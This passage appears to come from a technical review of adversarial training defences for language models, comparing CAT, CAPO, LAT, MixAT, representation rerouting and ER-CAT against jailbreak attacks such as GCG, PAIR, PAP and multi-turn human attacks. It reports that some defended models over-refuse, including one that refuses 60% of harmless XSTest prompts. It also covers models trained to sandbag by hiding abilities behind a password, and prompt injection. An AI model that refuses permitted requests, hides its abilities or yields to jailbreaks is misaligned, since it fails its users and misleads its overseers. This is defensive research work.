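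However, the rerouted model refused more than half of the harmless prompts in PHTest. Lu and colleagues found that activations for questions such as how a drug harms the body lie close to those for harmful text, and rerouting disrupts both. Zou and colleagues reported a small rise in refusals, but they measured it on ordinary user requests, few of which lie so close to harmful text. XSTest would have been a harder test, but it was already in their retain set.

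In X-Boundary, Lu and colleagues add borderline harmless questions to the retain set and a third loss that separates them from harmful text. Training already tends to move harmful activations towards those of refusals, so this loss acts on the refusals instead, pushing their activations to a right angle from those of the borderline questions. This brought the refusal rate on OR-Bench back to the original model's level with almost no loss of robustness, but on PHTest the model still refused twice as many harmless prompts as the original.

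### Whether the harmful ability is still there

Rerouting changes the activations that lead to a harmful answer, but the knowledge behind the answer may remain. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested this on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. On a model with only this password lock, a fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance. After rerouting, the same edit recovered nothing, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. But when given the password, the rerouted model performed almost as well as one that had never hidden the ability. Disabling the rerouting adapter returned the model to the password lock alone.

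In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning quickly restored the biology knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed. The two results come from different models and tasks, so they don't settle how hard rerouting is to undo. In both cases, though, the suppressed ability was still in the weights.

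## How far robustness carries over to jailbreaks written in text

Embedding-space adversarial training and latent adversarial training (LAT) train a model on vectors that probably match no prompt, but most attackers can only enter text. These methods are therefore useful for a chatbot only if robustness to continuous attacks transfers to discrete ones. It does transfer, but much more to some kinds of text attack than to others.

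### Measuring transfer

Let $A$ be a discrete attack, $f_0$ the original model and $f_1$ the same model after continuous training. The share of the attack's successes that training removed is

$$T_A = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_A(f_1)}{\mathrm{ASR}_A(f_0)}$$

A value of 1 means that the attack no longer works, 0 means that training made no difference, and a negative value means that training made the model easier to attack. A high value is good evidence of transfer only if four conditions hold:

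- Training did not use $A$ or prompts like those it produces.
- The attacker optimises against $f_1$, because prompts optimised against $f_0$ make the defence look better than it is. Dékány and colleagues found that PAIR prompts written for the original Zephyr-7B succeeded on 15% of requests against a version trained with CAT. PAIR prompts written for that version succeeded on 55%.
- The same fine-tuning without perturbations removes fewer successes.
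- The model still answers harmless requests.

Attackers can choose their attack, so the general claim that robustness carries over to text is false if $T_A$ is near zero for even one kind of text attack. A narrower claim, such as one about optimised suffixes, could still be true.

### CAT and CAPO, attack by attack

Xhonneux and colleagues trained only on perturbed embeddings and then attacked each model in text, using 40 requests from HarmBench. The table gives attack success before and after training. (For Gemma with CAPO and Zephyr with CAT, the paper's chart and appendix disagree, and these are the appendix's higher figures.)

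| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 87.5% → 20% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 7.5% |
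| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |

Training removed at least three quarters of GCG's successes in every row. A many-shot attack with 64 examples of compliance succeeded on every request against the original Mistral and on none after CAT. Such a long prompt lies outside every ball that CAT searched, so the protection must have come from generalisation.

For PAIR, $T_A$ ranges from 0 on Phi-3-mini with CAT to 1 on the same model with CAPO. On Mistral, CAT removed 80% of GCG's successes but only 14% of PAIR's. CAPO did far better against PAIR on Mistral, but the CAPO version refused about 36% of a set of harmless commands, while the CAT version answered all of them. The clearest success is Phi-3-mini with CAPO, which resisted all three attacks and still answered 90% of the harmless commands.

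The control run without perturbations, which left GCG's success almost unchanged, did not include PAIR, so these experiments don't show how much the perturbations contributed to the PAIR results. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues on Llama-3-8B suggest that embedding perturbations can help against PAIR, at least when combined with LAT.

An average across attacks can hide this unevenness. In the WARDEN experiments, for example, CAT's 10% average on Mistral left out PAIR, the attack against which CAT had done worst on the same base model.

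### A correlation based on four models

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 ($p = 0.0075$) between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG. The $p$-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the two losses were unrelated. They take the correlation as a sign that robustness to continuous attacks during training can serve as a proxy for robustness to discrete attacks later.

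The two numbers together reveal the sample size. The usual test converts a correlation $r$ across $n$ points into

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with a $t$ distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For $n = 4$ and a positive $r$, the two-sided $p$-value simplifies to exactly $1 - r$. A $p$ of 0.0075 therefore corresponds to $r = 0.9925$, which rounds to 0.99. With three points, a correlation of 0.99 would give a $p$ of about 0.09, and with five points about 0.001, so only four points fit.

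All four models are versions of Gemma-2B trained with CAPO. They probably differ only in perturbation radius, since the paper compares four radii from 0.0125 to 0.1. One is probably the version that resisted GCG best but scored zero on MMLU. A model that has stopped answering questions assigns a low probability to the opening of a harmful response under any attack, so it would have a high loss on both axes even if it weren't especially robust.

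One extreme point can also create a correlation by itself. For example, four hypothetical models might have GCG losses of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 15, and continuous-attack losses of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 10. Among the first three, the more robust a model is to one attack, the less robust it is to the other, but the correlation across all four is 0.99 ($p$ = 0.008).

The result is still some evidence that, with one model and one training method, a setting that increased robustness to continuous attacks also increased robustness to GCG. It provides no evidence about PAIR, or about whether the relationship holds between models that different people trained in different ways.

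### What 40 requests can establish

If an attack's true success rate is $q$ and requests are independent, the probability of seeing no success in 40 requests is $(1-q)^{40}$. This falls to 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

so a reported 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. To bring the bound below 1%, a tester would need 299 requests without a success.

Differences between two rates are even less certain than the rates themselves. With CAT, GCG's successes on Mistral fell from 35 requests to 7, a drop that chance alone would be very unlikely to produce. PAIR's successes fell from 36 to 31, and chance could easily explain that.

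Attacks are random, so repeating one on the same requests can give a different success rate. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times on the same 40 requests against the released CAT version of Zephyr, and it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of them. A single run could therefore have made CAT look either weak against PAIR or almost fully robust to it. The rates varied much less for the original model, which almost every attack could break.

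Results from different laboratories vary even more. Against the same released R2D2 model, PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests in the HarmBench paper and on 7.5% in tests by Dékány and colleagues. Xhonneux and colleagues give 40% in their text and 60% in their table. When Dékány and colleagues switched to 40 harmful prompts from XSTest, PAIR's success rate rose from 7.5% to 87.5%. Comparisons between two defences are therefore more reliable when the figures come from the same paper, and preferably from several runs.

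Measured robustness also depends on whether researchers average repeated attempts or count a prompt as successful if any attempt works. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* uses each jailbreak prompt five times and reports the average success rate. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the average would be 20%, but an attacker would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time.

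### Perturbing jailbreaks instead of plain requests

Dékány and colleagues argue that continuous training by itself leaves models open to a diverse set of discrete attacks, because most perturbed embeddings match no tokens. To test this, they count a request as broken if at least one attack succeeds on it. For $N$ requests and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, the "at least one" attack success rate is

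$$\mathrm{ALO} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} c\big(f(x_i^{A}),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i^A$ is the prompt that attack $A$ produced for request $i$, and $c$ is the judge. Different attacks tend to break different requests, so this worst-case rate can be much higher than any individual one. No single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests against the released CAT version of Zephyr, but at least one succeeded on 70%.

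The worst-case rate also includes the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless responses and its errors were independent, 13% of requests that drew seven harmless responses would still be counted as jailbroken. The worst-case rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, though this affects all the models in a comparison.

Their method, MixAT, moves the balls that CAT searches. It first has a language model reword the harmful request persuasively, choosing among 40 strategies from an existing attack called PAP. It then runs CAT's ten-step search around the embeddings of the reworded prompt. With $R(x)$ as the set of rewordings, the adversary can reach

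$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Half of the training batches use these perturbed rewordings and half use perturbed plain requests. The rewordings serve as extra centres, and no ball around the plain request can contain the longer ones. But the radius is the same as for Zephyr with CAT, so each ball probably still contains only one real prompt.

Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on each ingredient separately. The table below shows attack success on 40 requests, and the last column combines all the attacks they used.

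| Training examples | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written templates | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed plain requests (CAT, short run) | 47.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 75% |
| Rewordings without perturbations | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Both kinds, in separate batches | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Perturbed rewordings and perturbed plain requests (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% |

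In the first two rows, training on continuous perturbations protected the model from suffixes and templates but left it vulnerable to persuasion, while training on persuasive text had the opposite effect. This is the clearest evidence that continuous and discrete training cover different failures.

It is less clear that the perturbations have to be applied to the rewordings themselves. Using separate batches for the two also achieved a worst-case rate of 15% when 70% of the batches, instead of half, contained rewordings. But across the ratios tested, the worst-case rate with separate batches ranged from 15% to 72.5%, while MixAT's ranged from 5% to 22.5%, so MixAT is at least much easier to tune.

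In the same experiments, Dékány and colleagues independently tested CAT on five other base models, retraining it from its public code. They were promoting a rival method, but their results follow the same pattern that Xhonneux and colleagues found on Mistral.

| Base model | GCG, before and after CAT | PAIR, before and after CAT | At least one attack, CAT | At least one attack, MixAT | Harmless XSTest prompts answered, original and MixAT |
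|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 55% | 67.5% | 15% | 98.8% → 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 80% → 37.5% | 95% → 80% | 95% | 52.5% | 99.2% → 55.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.5% → 7.5% | 67.5% → 70% | 82.5% | 25% | 98% → 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% → 20% | 77.5% → 75% | 82.5% | 12.5% | 94.4% → 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% → 5% | 82.5% → 72.5% | 92.5% | 15% | 99.2% → 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 65% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 98.8% → 47.2% |

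CAT prevented most of GCG's successes on five of the six models and about half on Mistral, but it hardly affected PAIR's success rate on four of the six. Models trained with LAT also remained vulnerable to text jailbreaks. The Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released had a worst-case attack success rate of 40%, but a model that Dékány and colleagues trained with the published LAT code had a rate of 67.5%.

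MixAT lowers the worst-case attack success rate on every model, including against attacks such as PAIR that it did not train on. PAIR's prompts resemble the PAP prompts used in MixAT's training, since a language model writes both in fluent English, so this is transfer to a similar attack. GCG differs more from PAP, and on Llama-3-8B it succeeded more often against MixAT (22.5%) than against CAT (7.5%). Adding some GCG prompts to MixAT's training data lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5%.

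The last column shows the downside of this robustness. Dékány and colleagues say MixAT has the best trade-off of the methods they compared, but on Llama-3-8B it refused 60% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Some of its resistance to persuasive attacks may come from refusing anything that sounds risky. The XSTest figure also varies widely with the random seed. Three training runs on Zephyr answered 88.4%, 74% and 62.8% of the prompts, while the worst-case attack rate was 12.5% in all three.

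Dékány and colleagues repeated the attacks that need less compute on 240 requests, and MixAT's worst-case rate on Zephyr rose from 0% on 40 requests to 6.7% on 240, close to the limit given by the sampling calculation above. When they trained and tested without their usual compression to four bits per weight, the worst-case rate rose from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT and from 67.5% to 90% for CAT.

Training is cheap. A MixAT run on Zephyr cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT, $8 for LAT and $192 for R2D2. MixAT costs less than CAT mainly because it makes two passes through the data instead of five. The version of MixAT with GCG prompts cost $80, and a run on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model cost $53. Testing takes more compute, since producing GCG attacks for 240 requests would have taken six days on one graphics card for each model.

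### More varied behaviour under attack

MixAT varies the prompts around which the adversary searches, while *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies what the model does under attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues object that LAT trains against one fixed harmful answer per request, and that removing a single refusal direction mostly produces direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also lead models to comply through role-play, in computer code or in another language.

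Their adversary looks for several directions at once. It adds each direction $v_k$ to the activations at an early layer and measures the shift $c_k$ this causes at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. It then maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$. If two directions each cause a shift of length 3, the nuclear norm is $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ when the shifts are identical and 6 when they are at right angles. The objective therefore favours shifts that are large and point in different directions.

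Chen and colleagues report that the perturbed models gave more varied harmful answers, and that training against these perturbations improved robustness to jailbreaks. They tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters against seven kinds of text attack, including multilingual prompts and prompts in code. The objective does not include harm, so some of the adversary's directions can produce nonsense, as in an untargeted attack. Each training step still uses only a handful of points, however different they are.

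### Whether attacks on vectors predict attacks in text

If the same models resisted both continuous attacks and text jailbreaks, developers could test with continuous attacks, which take much less compute. The four Gemma models were too few and too similar to show whether this is true. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on a larger scale in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

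They first used eight unlearning methods to train Llama-3-8B to forget biology that could help someone do harm. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one released model, for a total of 65. They then attacked each model in 11 ways and measured how much its accuracy on biology questions recovered. Five attacks used text, two perturbed embeddings or hidden activations, and four fine-tuned the model or deleted some of its weights.

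The success of the embedding and activation attacks correlated with that of the best text attack. Many of the 65 models are snapshots of the same run, so they are not independent, and Che and colleagues warn against reading their $p$-values as formal tests. They also tried a text attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the rest of the team. Correlations with the success of that attack were weaker, and the clearest ones involved deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text rather than perturbing vectors.

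Fine-tuning on a few biology papers recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the secret attack on 60. Che and colleagues propose tampering attacks like this one as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, but the estimate can be far too high. On the best model trained with representation rerouting, the best text attack raised accuracy from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

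The results for jailbreaks are less encouraging. Che and colleagues ran similar attacks on nine versions of Llama-3-8B, including one trained with LAT and one with rerouting, and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of single-turn text attacks. With only nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Still, a low success rate for continuous attacks has not yet been shown to be a reliable sign of resistance to jailbreaks.

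The tampering attacks did correlate well with Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. However, one of the nine models had been fine-tuned to comply with everything. Attacks can barely increase such a model's compliance, so its point is near zero on every axis, and a point like that can produce a correlation, as the extreme point does in the made-up example.

### People with several turns

The text attacks on CAT, CAPO and MixAT above were all automated and limited to a single message. Li and colleagues compared their human attackers, who could use several turns, with six automated attacks on the same 240 requests, using defended versions of Llama-3-8B as targets. They counted the automated attacks as successful on a request if any of the six worked. DeRTA, the third method in the table, trains a model to break off a harmful answer partway through.

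| Defence | PAIR | GCG | Any of six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 5.4% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 2.9% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTA | 29.6% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

LAT and rerouting perform almost equally well against automated attacks. Human attackers, however, broke the LAT model on 181 requests and the rerouted model on 124, a gap far too large to be sampling error. The automated results therefore predicted neither the level of risk nor the difference between the two defences.

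Li and colleagues warn against comparing the last two columns directly. The human attacks ran over several turns and allowed up to three attempts by different people, while some automated attacks had access to the model's weights. Different people also attacked different models. The counting rule favoured the defences, though, since a human jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and an automatic judge both found it harmful.

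Nobody attacked the original Llama-3-8B by hand under the same conditions, so the experiment lacks the baseline needed to measure transfer, and $T_A$ for human attackers is unknown. LAT may have prevented many of the jailbreaks that would have worked on the original model, or hardly any. The 75.4% result shows only that LAT's near-immunity to automated attacks does not extend to a determined person.

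The same team also used the company's API to test Cygnet, a commercial model built on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. Human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, more often than against the openly released rerouted model. Cygnet's developers had reported that every text attack they tried failed completely, although they may have tested it with a different system prompt.

### Larger and deployed models

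Xhonneux and colleagues stopped at 7 billion parameters and say they lacked the computing power to try models of 70 billion or more. The experiments on LAT and WARDEN also used models below 10 billion. MixAT's tests at 14 and 32 billion parameters, which include CAT, are therefore the most useful evidence on scale. On Qwen2.5-32B, CAT removed 82% of GCG's successes and 33% of PAIR's. Its robustness transferred as unevenly there as on the small models.

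There is little reason to expect robustness to carry over to jailbreaks written in text. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five developers. Size did not predict how well a model resisted attack, and the models' ranking changed depending on how the researchers judged success.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a related method, which trains a model so that its activations on a jailbreak prompt match those on the plain request. Each defended model then faced a new attacker trained against it with reinforcement learning, a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts. On held-out requests, the attacker's success rate fell from 94% to 1% for GPT-OSS-20B (95% interval 0% to 6%), from 100% to 0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 100%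 to 14% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. These results support training on activations. But because the method starts from real jailbreak text, they can't show that robustness to vectors no text can produce carries over to jailbreaks written in text.

Outsiders can measure the robustness of deployed frontier models but can't easily trace it to a training method. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Two automated attacks, PAP and a relative of PAIR called TAP, succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. These rates are far below those for most of the small models above, but they reflect everything the developer did to train and protect each model. To learn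 what continuous training contributes at this scale, a developer would have to train two versions of a frontier model, one with perturbations and one without, and attack both in text.

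## Explanations for why robustness carries over

The balls that CAT searches probably contain one real prompt each, yet training on them protects models against suffixes and templates that lie outside every ball. This may be because the model becomes smoother around harmful prompts, so that small changes no longer make it comply. Training may instead strengthen an internal mechanism that many jailbreaks have to overcome, or teach the model to refuse a style of request. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different weaknesses.

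### Smoothness around harmful prompts

Suppose a model's log-odds of complying with a harmful request are −2.5, and moving a token's embedding changes them by at most 4 per unit of distance. Replacing a token with one 0.63 away can then raise the log-odds by about 2.5, just enough to make compliance as likely as refusal. If training halves that limit to 2 per unit, the same replacement adds at most 1.26, so the attacker needs at least two such replacements.

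This calculation assumes that the slope stays low over the whole distance of 0.63, but an adversary with a radius of 0.05 checks less than a tenth of that distance. The calculation also leaves out suffixes, which add vectors instead of moving existing ones. It can explain resistance to suffixes only if training also made the model less sensitive to added text.

If robustness transfers because of smoothness, continuous training should work best against attacks that exploit odd details of a prompt and worst against attacks that reword the whole prompt. Hu and colleagues found roughly this pattern on Llama-3-8B. The Best-of-N attack in the table tries many random alterations of the same request.

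| Attack | Original | CAT | Trained on diffusion-model prompts, no perturbations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 99% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| Prompts from a diffusion model | 98% | 88% | 23% | 32% |

Hu and colleagues distinguish prompts that exploit one model's peculiarities, as GCG's do, from prompts that a harmful answer would naturally follow. The diffusion model generates the second kind, which also worked on other models much more often than GCG's prompts did. Making a model smoother would remove some of its peculiarities, but the model would still answer prompts that naturally lead to a harmful answer.

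Some evidence also counts against the smoothness explanation. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) measured how sharply outputs can change around different inputs in models trained on text from an artificial grammar. Ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced this sharpness around unsafe inputs and increased it around safe ones. On this measure, jailbreak inputs looked more like safe ones, so smoothness around a plain harmful request need not extend to its jailbroken version. Perturbations during training might extend it further.

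Smoothness should also help with failures that don't involve refusing. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested embedding-space training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads while working for a user. The model should ignore those instructions and carry out the user's request. The adversary inserted ten vectors into the injected text and optimised them for five or ten steps. Injections succeeded 98.1% of the time against the original Llama-3.1-8B, 1.8% after training on fixed text injections, and between 2.2% and 7.0% across six versions of embedding-space training. One of those six versions also cut accuracy on a knowledge test from 46.5% to 25.9%.

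The perturbations therefore added nothing here. But this was not a good test of smoothness, because the adversary inserted new vectors instead of moving existing ones, and because training on fixed text had left almost no room for improvement.

### A theorem about linear transformers

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove what amounts to a mathematical version of the smoothness explanation. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

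Each prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input with its answer, followed by a new input. The answers follow a linear rule that differs from prompt to prompt. If the examples pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, the right answer for 4 is 12. The model is a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps. An embedding matrix $W$ first turns each input into an embedding.

During training, an adversary moves the embedding of every example by up to ε to make the model's answer as wrong as possible. At test time, an attacker moves the last $M$ inputs by up to ρ each, before the model embeds them. These last examples stand in for a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang prove that

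$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

where

- $R$ is the robust risk, half the squared error under the worst attack, averaged over tasks.
- $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $M$ is the number that the attacker changes.
- ρ is the largest distance the attacker may move an input at test time.
- ε is the largest distance the adversary may move an embedding in training.
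- $d$ is the number of dimensions of the embedding space.
- $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the singular values of the trained matrix $W$, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest.
- $O(\cdot)$ hides constants that depend on how the inputs are distributed.

(The proof appears to lose a factor of $M$. If two examples both have the answer 1 and the attacker moves both inputs by ρ in the same direction, the effects add up to 2ρ. The square of that is 4ρ², but the proof allows only 2ρ². The term should probably be $M^2\rho^2/N^2$. This doesn't affect how the bound depends on ε.)

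With $W$ fixed, ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger training radius lowers the bound. If the singular values are 2 and 1, the numerator is $2^4 + 1^4 = 17$. Leaving aside the factor for the attack, the fraction is 17 when ε is 0, 8.5 when ε is 1, and 1 when ε is 2.

The formula for the trained model shows why. In one dimension, with many examples and inputs of variance 1, the model multiplies the right answer by

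$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2}$$

With σ = 1, the model outputs 12 when ε is 0, 6 when ε is 1, and 1.2 when ε is 3. The effect of any attack on the examples shrinks by the same factor. The model becomes more robust by responding less to everything in its prompt, including the parts needed for a correct answer.

The suffix attack comes from an earlier paper, *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), which proves for a similar linear model that training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to keep a bound of the same order against suffixes of length $M$. Leaving constants aside, training on 10-token suffixes would protect against 100-token ones. The training attacks were already suffixes, so the result concerns transfer between lengths.

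### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives an upper bound on the risk, so the actual risk could stay the same or rise while the bound falls. The bound is also loose. Its $O(1)$ term, which does not shrink with ε, is the average squared size of the right answer, and a model that always answered zero would have a risk of only half that. So no value of ε is large enough for the theorem to guarantee that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt. The proof drops the term that would lower the bound when the model answers correctly.

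The bound falls with ε only if $W$ stays the same, but training can change $W$. If ε doubles and every singular value doubles too, the fraction is unchanged. The training loss even favours larger embeddings. In the one-dimensional case, once the other weights have their best values, the loss is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2}$$

which falls towards zero as σ grows. The model's answers then return to full size, and so does the effect of an attack. This may matter little in short training runs on language models. In Fu and Wang's experiments with their own method, the mean singular value changed by less than 2%.

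That loss is itself a surrogate, an upper bound that Fu and Wang minimised because they could not solve the original min-max problem exactly. The theorem applies to the model trained on this bound.

The model is also linear and predicts numbers instead of choosing whether to refuse. Fu and Wang argue that its embedding step resembles a language model's, because looking up a token is the same as multiplying $W$ by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. But any two such vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart with no token between them, while the theorem's attacker can move an input by any distance up to ρ.

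If an input is perturbed by at most $\rho$, its embedding changes by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the embedding matrix. If this bound is less than $\varepsilon$, the radius searched in training, every such attack at test time lies inside the searched region. Real adversarial suffixes never lie inside that region, so the theorem doesn't explain why robustness transfers to them, which is the part of transfer that most needs explaining.

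### ER-CAT, the method derived from the bound

The bound is smaller when no singular value is very large or very small. Replacing the values 2 and 1 with 1.5 and 1.5 reduces the fraction from 17 to 2, even with ε = 0. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss that pulls the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the embedding matrix towards their mean $\bar\sigma$:

$$\beta \sum_{i=1}^{d} (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2$$

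They call the method embedding-regularised continuous adversarial training (ER-CAT). They compared it with CAT on six chat models and six text attacks, using 100 harmful requests and averaging repeated attempts. To measure usefulness, they had a language model compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model and recorded how often the tested model's answers were preferred, adjusted for length.

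| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
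| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

ER-CAT restored most of the usefulness that Vicuna had lost under CAT, and GCG's success rose by only about four points, but PAIR's success rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. Llama-2 lost under two points of win rate and became clearly more robust. Llama-3.1 lost 16 points of win rate, while GCG's success fell by only one point and the success of BEAST, another suffix attack, rose from 4.4% to 9.0%. ER-CAT did not improve both the win rate and resistance to GCG on any of the six models.

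These results barely test the theorem, because CAT and ER-CAT differ in the weight of the adversarial loss as well as in the penalty. Fu and Wang set the weight to 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna was more useful and slightly less robust with ER-CAT. Running CAT with a weight of 0.1 would show how much the penalty contributes.

Changing the penalty's coefficient β also had little consistent effect. When Fu and Wang raised β from 0.2 to 1.0, GCG's success rate moved between 12.0% and 30.0% on Vicuna without a trend, and stayed between 14.2% and 18.8% on Qwen2.5. They suggest that the optimiser, AdamW, cancels changes in β by rescaling gradients. That is plausible if the penalty dominates the updates to the embedding matrix. The penalty did make the singular values more even, but Fu and Wang say the change may have been too small.

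Varying ε would test the theorem more directly. The paper reports training Vicuna and Qwen2.5 with radii from 0 to 0.1, but its discussion compares CAT with ER-CAT and doesn't cover whether attack success fell steadily as ε grew. It does report that CAT's usefulness on Vicuna fell quickly, as one would expect if larger radii make a model respond less to its prompt.

### A mechanism that many jailbreaks must defeat

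Each of Fu and Wang's runs used only 480 perturbed prompts, yet CAT cut the GCG attack's success rate on Mistral from 74.6% to 7.4%. Training on so few examples seems more likely to strengthen something the model already has than to teach it about each kind of jailbreak.

The refusal direction is the obvious candidate. Yu and colleagues found that four different text attacks move activations against this direction, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured the size of the effect in a Llama-3-8B model that the researchers had trained to refuse through several directions. Jailbreak prompts reduced the activations' alignment with each of the first five directions by between 10% and 58%, which weakened the refusal signal but did not remove it.

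Suppose a model refuses when the refusal component of its activation is at least 1, and a plain harmful request produces a component of 2. A jailbreak that weakens the component by 58% leaves 0.84, and the model complies. If training raises the original component to 4, the same jailbreak leaves 1.68, and the model refuses. An attacker who can edit activations and set the component to zero succeeds in both cases. If this explanation is right, training should protect against text attacks that work through the refusal direction, but not necessarily against attacks that remove it directly.

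Yu and colleagues' results partly fit. The table shows attack success after refusal training without perturbations, and then after CAT.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28.3%, 11.8% | 29.1%, 16.1% | 50.8%, 36.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.5%, 19.9% | 43.4%, 45.7% | 70.0%, 67.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 54.7%, 14.9% | 29.5%, 14.8% | 44.2%, 64.4% |

On Gemma, CAT made both text attacks, PAIR and GCG, much less successful, but it left the model more vulnerable to removal of the refusal direction than plain refusal training did. We would expect this if CAT strengthened one signal without giving the model a backup. The Mistral results are harder to explain. Both attacks work against the refusal direction, so a stronger signal should have weakened both, but CAT made only GCG less successful.

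*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) also casts doubt on the idea that jailbreaks share a single mechanism. It trained probes on nine kinds of attack to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed, then tested them on a tenth kind. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and often below chance. This result doesn't rule out a shared last step, because different attacks may still weaken the same refusal signal by different routes.

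### How latent adversarial training encodes refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change inside trained models. They compared the ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model with a version trained on perturbed embeddings and a version trained with LAT at layer 4. They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and calculated the difference between the activations in each pair. They then applied singular value decomposition to these differences to find the directions that account for most of the variation.

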